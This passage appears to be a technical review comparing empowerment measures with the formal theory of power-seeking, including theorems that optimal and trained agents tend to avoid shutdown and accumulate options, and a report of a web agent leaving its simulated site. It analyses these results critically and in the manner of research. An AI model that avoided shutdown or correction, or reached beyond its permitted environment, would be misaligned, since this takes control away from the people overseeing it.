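Small samples can also make individual capacity estimates too high. Suppose two buttons trigger the same fair coin toss, and someone presses each button once. Half the time the two results differ and the buttons seem to give 1 bit of control, so the estimate averages 0.5 bits when the true value is 0. Lidayan and colleagues treat the result of an untried action as uniformly random, which they expect to give low empowerment. But if the player has tried one action and seen a single result, an untried action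 that could lead to any of many states looks clearly different, and the state scores nearly 1 bit.

Adults had higher empowerment totals than children and all the agents. Among both adults and children, those with higher totals tended to achieve more in the game. The variety of states visited also correlated with achievement, but it rose quickly and then levelled off, while the empowerment total kept rising steadily.

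This pattern fits the idea that players first discover what is there and then learn to control it, but it doesn't show that they were trying to gain control. Getting wood and making tools brings a player into new states where more actions work, so progress for any reason would raise the total. Earlier experience could also contribute, since 54% of the adults and 77% of the children had played Minecraft before.

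### Language-model agents and a login page

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures the influence of language models that act through text, for example by browsing websites. It calculates their empowerment from records of runs on ordinary tasks, measuring how much information one action gives about the state at a random later time, averaged over the states the agent visited. This is effective empowerment rather than a channel capacity, because it uses the agent's own action probabilities instead of maximising over them.

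The EELMA method converts each text into a short list of numbers, then trains two InfoNCE scoring functions. One takes the current text as input, and the other also takes the action. The estimate is the average difference between their scores. With 256 samples in each comparison, each training objective can't exceed 8 bits.

The final estimates were all below 1 bit, but the ceiling could still have affected them. If the current text alone is almost enough to identify the future among 256 candidates, including the action can improve the second function's score only slightly. The final estimate can also be too high or too low, because the difference between the scores is not a lower bound, even though each objective is.

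Song and colleagues checked the method in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also estimate the value by counting transitions. The two sets of estimates ranked states similarly, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. An agent had very little empowerment when fixed boxes shut it in, more when it had an open route, and the most when it could move the boxes.

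The method was less accurate when a language model rephrased the puzzle states. The average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, compared with 0.295 bits from direct counting. This is hard to reconcile with a separate comparison in the same paper, where the typical error for rephrased puzzle states was only 0.127 bits.

The agent's skill had a large effect on the measurements. When the agent was not told to reason before acting, its measured empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. The same moves were still available, so its potential empowerment hadn't changed.

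On simulated websites from WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, agents with higher empowerment generally did better on three of the four sites, with no clear relationship on the shopping site. On a copy of Reddit, one of Alibaba's Qwen models left the simulation for outside pages in 43 of 106 runs. Leaving raised its measured empowerment but didn't help with its tasks.

In the retail section of a customer-service test, smaller Qwen models had higher empowerment than larger ones because they made up many invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages. These messages raise measured empowerment because they are distinguishable results of the agent's actions, even though they are useless for the task. Higher empowerment after an agent gets tools therefore does not necessarily mean that it can use them well.

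The study's test of access used a shop's administration site with automatic login turned off. Agents had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before they could do their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Without that memory, it failed in all 20 runs. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 runs even with that memory.

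Song and colleagues estimated the influence of each typing action, then averaged the estimates within each run before averaging across runs. Valid entries averaged 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094. For passwords alone, the averages were 0.154 and −0.112 bits. Valid usernames also scored higher than invalid ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, with only 22 invalid username entries. True influence can't be negative, so the estimates for invalid entries must be too low on average.

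The figure of 0.268 bits isn't the amount of empowerment that the credentials add. It measures how much the action changes what is likely to happen, compared with what the agent usually does from the same state:

E[log₂ ( p(s* | s, a) / p(s* | s) )]

Here s* is the later state. A rare action can score highly even if it destroys the agent's options. Suppose an agent beside an inescapable pit jumps in one time in 100. If we can tell whether it jumped, the jump scores log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, even though the agent has 0 bits of empowerment in the pit.

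Logging in opens more pages, so the higher score may partly reflect better access. To measure the gain from logging in, we would need to compare potential empowerment just before and just after the login, with the same horizon and observations. At a long enough horizon, an agent that can find the password can already reach those pages before it logs in, just as the corridor agent can reach the far cells before it picks up the key.

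## What the theorems about power-seeking optimal policies prove

An empowerment maximiser collects options because its objective rewards them. Agents with other objectives might also collect options, as a means to their goals. Some researchers expect this of almost any sufficiently intelligent agent, while others think those researchers are projecting human drives onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) addresses the dispute by proving what the best policies for different goals have in common.

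The theorems model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function R gives each state a number for how much the agent's goal favours it. An optimal policy earns the largest possible discounted sum of rewards. The theorems hold the environment fixed and vary the reward function, so they describe how many goals favour an action, not what any particular agent wants.

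### Options as visit distributions

Suppose the agent follows some policy from state s. The policy's visit distribution lists the expected number of visits to each state x, with later visits counting for less:

f(x) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = x), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here γ is the discount rate and sₜ is the state at step t. A policy's value is the sum of the entries in its visit distribution, each multiplied by the reward of its state. Two policies with the same visit distribution therefore have the same value under every reward function. Turner and colleagues treat the set of visit distributions available from a state as the agent's options there.

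Take a graph with four states:

```
start -- left  --> a   (stay for ever)
start -- right --> b   (stay for ever, or move on to c and stay there)
```

With γ = 0.9, going left gives one visit to the start and 9 discounted visits to a. Going right gives either 9 visits to b, or 0.9 visits to b and 8.1 to c.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many reward functions:

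POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the value of starting in s and following an optimal policy for R, and E is the average over reward functions R drawn from a chosen distribution.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the present state's reward whatever it does next. Without the subtraction, a state could look powerful only because the distribution gives it high rewards. The weights on the remaining steps sum to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by this total turns the sum into an average reward per step and keeps it finite as γ approaches 1.

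Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent in a can only stay there, so the POWER of a is the average reward, 1/2. An agent in b can settle in b or c, whichever has the higher reward. The larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, so b has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate. The largest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1).

POWER also depends on how long the agent can stay in a state. If the agent had to return to b after each visit to c, the POWER of b would be (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, because the agent could collect a high reward in c only every other step.

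POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only being in a, then a has the highest possible POWER. To say that b offers more control than a in general, Turner and colleagues needed a comparison that doesn't depend on choosing one distribution.

### The permutation argument

In these theorems, the orbit of a reward function is the set of all rearrangements of its rewards over the states. One action "tends to be optimal" over another if, in every orbit, it is better under at least as many rearrangements as it is worse. Ties don't count, so "most" means at least half of the rearrangements where one action is better than the other.

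In the small graph, let the rewards of a, b and c be 10, 5 and 0 in some order. We can ignore the reward of the start because the agent collects it exactly once on either route. At γ = 0.9, going left earns an average future reward equal to the reward of a. Going right earns the reward of b, or 0.1 times the reward of b plus 0.9 times the reward of c, whichever is larger.

| Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c | Going left | Going right | Optimal |
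|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | right |

Right wins by four to two. The proof that right can never lose the count, for any rewards and any discount rate, takes four steps:

1. Suppose going left is strictly better. Then a has a higher reward than b, because the agent could have gone right and stayed in b.
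2. Swap the rewards of a and b. Going right and staying in b now earns what going left earned before, and going left earns less.
3. So going right is now strictly better.
4. Different rearrangements remain different after the swap, so every win for left has its own matching win for right.

The margin can be zero. At γ = 0.4, an agent with rewards of 5, 0 and 10 in a, b and c prefers to go left because c is too far away, and the six arrangements of these rewards split three to three between left and right. But if one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the count favors right two to one at every discount rate between 0 and 1.

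The same definition applies to distributions of reward functions, which can be rearranged in the same way. If the rewards of all states are independent and identically distributed, rearranging them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member and the comparison must hold for that distribution itself.

### From more options to avoiding shutdown

By Proposition 6.6, state s has at least as much POWER as state s′ for most reward distributions, at every discount rate, if relabeling states by swapping some pairs can make the options available from s′ a subset of those available from s. Options that are never the unique best for any reward function don't count, such as alternating between two states when the agent could stay in either. In the small graph, b meets this condition relative to a.

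These majorities compare only two states at a time. Even if most distributions favour s over s′ and most favour s′ over s″, most may not agree with the whole ranking, because the two majorities may consist of different distributions.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions. If the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after the other, the first action tends to lead to more POWER and tends to be optimal. The claim about POWER requires that the agent cannot return to its present state after taking the action with fewer options. The claim about optimality requires that the agent can reach the regions the two actions open only by taking those actions. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room containing a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce the robot's options, so they suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid doing so.

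Exact copies of whole sets of options are rare, because the routes have to match as well as the destinations. The later results avoid this requirement by considering an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. Only the agent's long-run pattern of visits then matters, not the rewards on the way. A recurrent state distribution records this pattern as the share of time spent in each state. Staying in b puts all the weight on b, and alternating between two states puts half on each.

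Theorem 6.13 applies to agents that maximise average reward. Suppose one set of long-run patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither set shares states with any pattern outside them that could be uniquely best. The agent then tends to end up in the larger set, but the theorem doesn't determine which route it takes.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to single states. If the agent could remain for ever in a particular state, and there is at least one other state where it could do so, then for most reward functions the best policy doesn't end up in that particular state. The agent may still pass through it, just as a robot may cross the centre of a room many times even if it tends not to stay there for ever.

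Shutdown is different if an MDP represents it as a state with no exit, because average-reward maximisers then tend to avoid it altogether. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where one move leads straight into a ghost and a permanent "game over" screen. A player who survives has thousands of other long-run patterns available. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore favour survival, although few of them resemble the usual score.

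The corollary by itself guarantees only half of the decided cases. If shutdown and one other resting place were the only long-run patterns, each would be best in half of the rearrangements, so neither would be favored.

### A fork with 12 end states on one side and 3 on the other

Differences in POWER are largest when a choice is hard to undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. This bound does not apply when the choice between two states is irreversible.

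Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to a junction from which it can enter any of 12 permanent end states, and the other leads to a junction with 3 such states. The agent can't turn back or wait at either junction. The figures for this example are calculated.

If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the 15 end states is equally likely to have the highest reward. An average-reward maximiser goes to the end state with the highest reward, so the larger side is optimal with probability 12/15, or 80%, whatever the shape of the distribution. For any 15 different fixed rewards, exactly 80% of the ways to assign them to the end states also put the highest one on the larger side.

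With rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the junction leading to 12 outcomes has a POWER of 12/13, or about 0.92, and the junction leading to 3 has a POWER of 3/4, or 0.75. The larger side is optimal four times as often, but the best reward available there is on average only 23% higher. Even when the best outcome for a goal is among the 12, one of the 3 may be nearly as good.

These POWER values are the same at every discount rate, because the agent leaves the junction after one step, but the 80% probability depends on the rate. At γ = 0, only the reward of the junction itself matters, so the agent chooses each side half the time. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the larger side is optimal about 79% of the time.

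The 80% probability applies to goals drawn at random, not to an agent whose goal we know. If the highest reward is on the smaller side, an average-reward maximiser always goes there. Designers may also make that outcome likely. For example, if they give each of the 3 end states on the smaller side a reward between 1 and 2, and each of the 12 on the larger side a reward between 0 and 1, the smaller side is always optimal.

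Theorem 6.13 still holds in this case, because it counts rearrangements of the designers' choice. There are 455 ways to place the three favoured rewards among the 15 end states, and 418 of them put at least two on the larger side, which makes that side more likely to be optimal. But the count is a reason to expect this agent to go there only if the rewards could have been placed differently. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely to arise than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

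### When seeking POWER is a detour

Defining POWER as an average of optimal values does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. Turner and colleagues show this with an environment where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the action leading to more POWER is optimal only one third of the time.

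In a simple graph, an agent can go from the start to x or directly to y. In x it can stay or move on to y, and in y it can stay or move on to z, which it can't leave. From x it can settle in any of the three states, so the POWER of x approaches 3/4. From y it can settle in only two, so the POWER of y is 2/3. But going to x makes sense only if x has the highest reward of the three, which happens one time in three, because the agent can reach y or z sooner by going directly to y.

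The difference arises because POWER measures how much the average goal could achieve from a state, while the probability of being optimal measures how often the agent should go there. The two agree at a fork if its branches share no long-run patterns and one branch contains a copy of the other. At such a fork, the action that tends to lead to more POWER also tends to be optimal for an average-reward maximiser. Turner and colleagues think these forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

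### Conditions, and the conjecture about resources

The theorems apply only to optimal policies in finite, fully observable MDPs whose rewards depend only on the state. Turner and colleagues noted that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expected the main conclusions to generalise but did not prove it.

The symmetry condition is also strict. Suppose every choice among the 12 end states carried a small chance of slipping into a different one, while the 3 remained reliable. No relabelling turns certain outcomes into uncertain ones, so Theorem 6.13 would no longer apply. Yet if slips were rare, the larger side would still be optimal for almost 80% of random goals. The theorems' conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for the tendency. The theorems also leave many pairs of options unranked, a limitation that *Will artificial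 agents pursue power by default?* (2025) considers common to notions of power that could predict behaviour.

The results on long-run patterns and shutdown concern an agent with a discount rate of γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left to future work whether the same holds for an action's probability of being optimal.

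None of the theorems concerns the accumulation of resources. In their discussion, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents in the environment. Thorstad's critique, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), notes that they don't argue for this conjecture at length. The model doesn't represent other agents as having goals or power of their own, and the 2021 paper concedes that there was no formal account of when POWER-seeking policies disempower others.

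The theorems can still apply to a resource if the environment has the right structure. If the 12 end states were open only to an agent that picked up a tool at the fork, then picking it up would be optimal for 80% of random goals. Applying the theorems this way requires showing that having the tool opens a larger set of lasting outcomes and that this set contains a copy of the set available without it, not just that the tool is useful for many things.

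### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the requirement of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a list of rewards, and chooses an outcome with some probability. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if every setting that favours A has n rearrangements that favour B, with no rearrangement used twice. It follows by counting that

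(number of settings that favour B) ≥ n × (number of settings that favour A)

in every orbit. For optimal choices at the fork, the 12 end states contain four separate copies of the 3, so n is 4. The bound is then four to one, which is exactly the ratio calculated above, whereas the 2021 theorem guaranteed only one to one. Turner and Tadepalli also strengthened the earlier result for the original paper's example graph, where avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of each orbit instead of half.

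Many procedures meet the definition. In one example, a Pac-Man player can be caught by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. A player that picks an outcome at random survives two times out of three under every setting, so it meets the definition without preferring any outcome, but a player that always walks into the ghost does not. The theorem therefore establishes a regularity in outcomes, and showing that an agent is pursuing power as a means to an end requires further evidence.

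Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge to argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. Suppose training rewards the player for the items it holds at the end. There are four kinds of item, and only the key is in the first room. For a perfect maximiser, at least three times as many rearrangements of the item values favour leaving the room as favour staying. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero in published tests, so it never obtained even the key. Changing the item values could not have trained it to leave, because it never experienced the rewards. An algorithm that explores well enough to find every item can learn to leave when the values favour it. The mathematics supports this comparison within the game. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the wider claim, that increasingly capable training will produce agents that seek power in the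 real world, is partly speculation.

In his dissertation, Turner (2022) draws the stronger practical conclusion that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours. Counting goals doesn't justify "very probably" unless we also know how training selects among them.

### What training leaves undetermined

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses this selection by defining the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, in the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end were both compatible with the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and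 went to the end.

Suppose a trained agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. Training didn't constrain the rewards of the states it can reach, so rearranging those rewards produces another goal compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward of shutdown with that of a state the agent can reach and keep revisiting. They assume that no reward is negative and that the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. If the discounted number of visits to the other state is greater than 1, the swap turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours continuing.

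With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so nine states give at least 90%. More distant states count when the discount rate γ is higher. At γ = 0.9, for example, a state where the agent can remain counts if it is at most 22 steps away.

The result replaces a count over all goals with a count over the goals that training has not ruled out, which is much closer to the practical question. It still relies on strong assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks one at random from the goals it has not ruled out. If training favours simple goals, or goals similar to the intended one, the fraction could be very different. They also exclude negative rewards, and this matters because an agent that expected a penalty at every step could prefer to shut down and receive the penalty only once.

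## Where empowerment and the theorems' measure of power agree and differ

Empowerment and POWER both depend on the futures that an agent can bring about. Empowerment measures how much those futures reveal about the agent's actions, while POWER measures how much reward the agent earns in the best of them, averaged over many reward functions.

The version of empowerment in *The Geometry of Empowerment* uses the same set of futures as POWER. Ji and colleagues read the state at a random stopping time, and the probability of stopping in a state is the discounted number of visits to it multiplied by 1 − γ. The two measures therefore differ only in how they turn that set into a number.

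### Adding an option never lowers either measure

Suppose an agent gains an option and keeps all its old ones, while the horizon, sensor, discount rate and distribution of reward functions stay the same. Empowerment can't fall:

1. The agent can still use any probabilities over its old options, by giving the new one a probability of zero.
2. Empowerment is a maximum over these probabilities, and a maximum over more choices is at least as large.

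POWER can't fall either:

1. Under each reward function, the best option in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one.
2. If no term in an average falls, the average doesn't fall.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves a more general version of the second result. This version also applies when the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, provided we relabel the rewards in the same way. The old options must still remain available, however. The corridor agent's heavy key could lower its empowerment because the key replaced fast moves with slow ones.

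Some new options add nothing to either measure. Suppose an agent can already choose between two outcomes and gains an action that picks one of them by a fair coin toss. The new action's expected reward is the average of the two rewards, so it never exceeds the higher one. The action doesn't raise empowerment either, because the agent could already produce the same mixture by choosing at random.

Ji and colleagues prove a result that shows where the two measures part. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q:

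D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log₂[p(s) / q(s)]

In the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, d(a) is the divergence of action a's distribution over future states from a central distribution q. When q is chosen to make the largest d(a) as small as possible, that largest value is the agent's empowerment, which is therefore a kind of radius around q. A new option raises empowerment only if its divergence from q is greater than this radius, but it can raise POWER whenever it is the best option for some reward functions.

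For example, suppose an agent has three actions, each aimed at a different permanent end state. Each reaches its target with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. The agent then gains a fourth action that leads to the first or second end state with equal probability. Its divergence from the centre is 0.585 bits, lower than the 0.663 bits of the original three, so empowerment stays at 0.663 bits. But the new action is the best choice when the first two end states are both good and the third is bad. With independent uniform rewards, it raises POWER from 0.675 to about 0.677.

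With these rewards, a new option can't raise empowerment without also raising POWER if both measures use the same set of visit distributions. An option that raises empowerment can't be a mixture of old ones, so it must be the best option for some reward functions, which raises POWER.

### Two bits, and odds of four to one

At the fork with 12 end states on one side and 3 on the other, the two junctions have a one-step empowerment of log₂ 12 and log₂ 3. The difference is 2 bits. The larger side is optimal for 80% of random goals, so the odds in its favour are 4 to 1, and log₂ 4 is also 2. For sides with N₁ and N₂ end states,

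log₂ N₁ − log₂ N₂ = log₂(N₁ / N₂) = log₂(odds that the first side is optimal)

Each extra bit of empowerment therefore doubles the odds. This identity is a calculation for forks of this kind, and it needs all of the following assumptions:

- The agent can reach every end state with certainty, and its sensor can tell them all apart. If the sensor merged the 12 end states into 6 pairs, the difference in empowerment would be 1 bit, but the odds would still be 4 to 1 because rewards depend on the real state.
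- The agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the logarithm of the odds is about 1.9. At γ = 0 the odds are even, so it is 0.
- Exactly one end state has the highest reward, and each is equally likely to be that one. If two end states always tied for the highest reward, the larger side would win 66 of the 105 possible placements, the smaller side would win 3, and 36 would be ties. The odds among the decided cases would be 22 to 1.
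- The two sides have no end states in common.

The last assumption often fails for resources, because an agent that acquires a tool usually keeps what it could do before. An agent that already holds the corridor key can reach 32 cells, including all 16 that it could reach without the key. Its empowerment at 23 steps is 1 bit higher with the key, but the odds aren't 2 to 1. If rewards depend only on the cell, the larger set contains a strictly better cell for half of all random goals, and the two sets tie for the other half.

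Overlap can even make the agent less likely to go to the state with more empowerment. In the earlier graph where seeking POWER was a detour, the agent could settle in any of three states from x but only two from y. At a horizon of two or more steps, x has 1.58 bits of empowerment and y has 1 bit, yet the odds are 2 to 1 against going to x.

### Bits keep growing while average reward levels off

With N reliable, permanent end states and independent uniform rewards, empowerment is log₂ N and POWER is N/(N + 1). Both rise with N, so they rank such states in the same order, but they grow very differently:

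| End states | Empowerment in bits | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.750 |
| 12 | 3.58 | 0.923 |
| 24 | 4.58 | 0.960 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 0.999999 |

Empowerment grows without limit as the number of end states, N, grows, and each doubling of N adds 1 bit. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is never more than the average of the highest reward anywhere in the environment, so it can't exceed 1 here. Going from 12 end states to 24 adds 0.037 to POWER, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only 0.0005.

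How soon POWER levels off depends on how the rewards are distributed. Suppose each end state independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a reward of 1, and otherwise has a reward of 0. An agent with 12 end states then has a POWER of 0.0119, and one with 24 has 0.0237, almost twice as much. The gains become small only when the agent has so many end states that at least one of them probably has a reward of 1.

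If rewards have no upper limit, POWER may not level off. With independent exponentially distributed rewards of mean 1, the highest of N rewards averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For large N, this sum grows by about 0.69 each time N doubles, so it grows logarithmically, as empowerment does. The formal definition of POWER excludes this case because it requires bounded rewards, but the example shows that the contrast between log N and N/(N + 1) comes partly from the choice of uniform rewards.

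A gain in bits therefore doesn't measure how much better off an agent is. Under uniform rewards, another bit is worth almost nothing to an agent with a million reliable outcomes, but it may nearly double the chance of success for an agent looking for something very rare.

### How noise can reverse the ranking

Noise can make the two measures rank two states in opposite orders. From state X, an agent can reliably reach either of two permanent end states. From state Y, it can aim at any of three such states, but it reaches its target with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1.

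X has 1 bit of empowerment. For Y, the formula for symmetric errors gives

log₂ 3 − H(0.2) − 0.2 log₂ 2 = 1.585 − 0.722 − 0.2 = 0.663 bits

With independent uniform rewards, the POWER of X is 2/3, or 0.667. An agent in Y should aim at the end state with the highest reward. It then gets 0.8 times the highest reward and 0.1 times each of the other two, which equals 0.7 times the highest reward plus 0.1 times the sum of all three. The highest of three uniform rewards averages 3/4 and their sum averages 3/2, so the POWER of Y is

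0.7 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.675

X therefore has more empowerment, and Y has more POWER. Errors lower empowerment because they make the agent's choices harder to infer from the results. They lower POWER only by reducing the agent's reward, and an agent that misses the best end state still gets the reward of another.

If Y's total error rate is e, its POWER is 0.75 − 0.375e. The two measures rank X and Y differently when e is between about 10.4% and 22.2%. Below that range Y ranks higher on both measures, and above it X does. In the example above, X and Y differ in POWER by only 0.008, so this pair proves that the rankings can differ but not that they often differ by much.

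### Turner's objections to empowerment

Turner and colleagues compare the two measures in an appendix to their 2021 paper, and Turner's dissertation has an appendix on the same comparison. They object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and doesn't account for the agent's discount rate. They support this with two kinds of counterexample.

In the first, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. In a simple example, the agent can go from a start state to x or y, and must then return to the start. At every odd horizon the agent can be in two places and has 1 bit of empowerment, and at every even horizon it has 0. Empowerment therefore does not converge as the horizon grows. With uniform rewards, POWER approaches 7/12, or about 0.583, as γ approaches 1.

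In the second kind, two states have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over its path. Suppose an agent goes first to one of two middle states and then to one of two permanent end states. In world A, each middle state leads to a different end state. In world B, the agent can reach either end state from either middle state.

```
World A:   start -> m1 -> e1          World B:   start -> m1 -> e1 or e2
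           start -> m2 -> e2                     start -> m2 -> e1 or e2
```

In both worlds, the agent can reach two states at every horizon, so its empowerment is always 1 bit. But in world B it can choose the better middle state and then the better end state, while in world A it may have to give up one to get the other. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 0.5, the start state has a POWER of 0.617 in world A and 0.667 in world B. For their own version of this example, Turner and colleagues prove that the more flexible state has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions, at every discount rate.

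They also suggest fixing this by using the channel capacity between the agent's actions and the whole state trajectory, considering only stationary policies, which always make the same choice in the same state. World A then has two possible trajectories and world B has four, so the agent has 1 bit in A and 2 bits in B. In the world with the forced return, there are two stationary policies, so the agent has 1 bit at every horizon.

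Later definitions of empowerment include parts of this repair. Ji and colleagues use a random stopping time, which ties the horizon to a discount rate and removes the alternation between odd and even horizons. It doesn't distinguish world A from world B, however. In each world, there is a probability γ that the agent leaves the start before it stops, and its final position then reveals one choice between two states, so both worlds score γ bits. The trajectory version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use does distinguish the two worlds.

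Using trajectories has its own drawback, which is that the order of an agent's visits counts as influence. Visiting x and then y produces a different trajectory from visiting y and then x. If the agent then settles in the same place either way, the two trajectories have the same long-run average reward under every reward function, so the order makes no difference to POWER at γ = 1.

Turner and colleagues conclude that POWER suits MDPs better than empowerment because it is defined using optimal value, and Turner writes in his dissertation that it "seems better" than empowerment. The first objection is strong against the original fixed-horizon definition of empowerment. But POWER requires choosing a reward distribution instead of a horizon, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can give any state the most POWER, so both measures depend on assumptions about what matters.

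The two measures also share a fault. Turner and colleagues point out that a policy exists that picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. Their example is a world with an enormous number of actions. From one state, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. From a different state, one action leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth.

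The right-hand state has more POWER because an agent can reach three end states from it. It also has more empowerment, 1.58 bits compared with 1. But an agent that has to discover the actions by trial and error would almost never find the two rare ones, so the left-hand state is more useful to it.

They therefore define a version of POWER that uses the policies the agent would actually find instead of optimal ones. With uniform rewards and no discounting, the starting state scores 1/2 when the agent acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the end states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. The distinction between the two versions of POWER resembles the one between effective and potential empowerment.

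### What empowerment guarantees about later rewards

Salge and colleagues proposed the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis", that empowerment can motivate behaviour that is useful for a wide range of goals. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for worlds with finitely many states. Suppose an agent learns a set of skills from some starting state, then finds out its reward function and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Let J be the average reward it gets this way over many reward functions.

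The theorem draws each state's reward independently from a bell curve with a mean of zero. If I is the mutual information between the agent's skill and its state at the random stopping time, then

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8

The denominator is about 2.02. I is in nats here, so each bit guarantees an average reward of at least about 0.34. An agent with only one skill would average zero. If the agent has learned the skills that maximise I, I is its potential empowerment.

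The proof combines two inequalities. First, the best skill for the reward function must do at least as well as any given skill or a skill chosen at random. The better of those two scores above zero on average, by an amount that grows with the difference between their visit distributions. Second, mutual information can be large only if these differences are large.

This result also gives a lower bound on POWER. No skill can beat an optimal policy, so J is at most γ times POWER if we let POWER use the same bell-curve rewards. POWER is therefore at least I/(2.02γ), which means a highly empowered agent in a finite world can't have very little POWER for these rewards.

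The guarantee is often much lower than the true value. For an agent that can reliably reach N end states, counting only those states, the figures are:

| End states | Guaranteed J | Actual J |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 5.64 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 25.1 |

Part of the growth in the last column comes from how the theorem scales rewards. With a uniform reference distribution, the variance of each state's reward equals the number of states. Ji and colleagues choose this scaling so that splitting a state into two equivalent ones doesn't change how much reward a skill can earn. In their experiments, the guarantee also weakened as the number of distinct skills grew, and got closer to the true value as the agent's control became more reliable.

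The theorem doesn't imply that an agent can adapt better in the more empowered of two states. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a pair like X and Y, except that the agent in their version of Y hits its target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two end states with probability 7/60. They find that X has higher empowerment but Y has higher J.

The reversal in that example depends on the scaling. The reward variance is 2 for X and 3 for Y, which gives J values of 0.80 and 0.95. If both variances were 1, the values would be 0.564 and 0.550, and X would lead on both measures. X also leads in POWER with uniform rewards, where the example's version of Y scores 0.6625. With the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 used above, Y has the higher J even when the variances are equal, 0.592 to 0.564. The example's conclusion is therefore right, but the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 support it better.

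The guarantee also fails outright in two kinds of world, the first of which has continuous states. Ji and colleagues prove that any number of distinguishable end states can fit into an arbitrarily small region. Suppose a robot arm can stop at 1,024 distinguishable points within one millimetre. At a discount rate of 0.99, it has about 9.9 bits of empowerment. But if reward changes by at most 1 unit per metre, the choice among these points can't change the arm's reward by more than 0.001. That limit would still hold with infinitely many points in the same millimetre, even though empowerment could then be infinite.

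The second failure occurs when rewards vary much more in some directions than in others. The guarantee shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation in the direction where rewards vary least, and disappears if that deviation is zero. For example, suppose each goal gives the same reward to all of 1,024 end states, though that reward differs greatly between goals. An agent that could choose among these states would have about 10 bits of empowerment at a discount rate near 1, but no goal would give it a reason to prefer one state to another.

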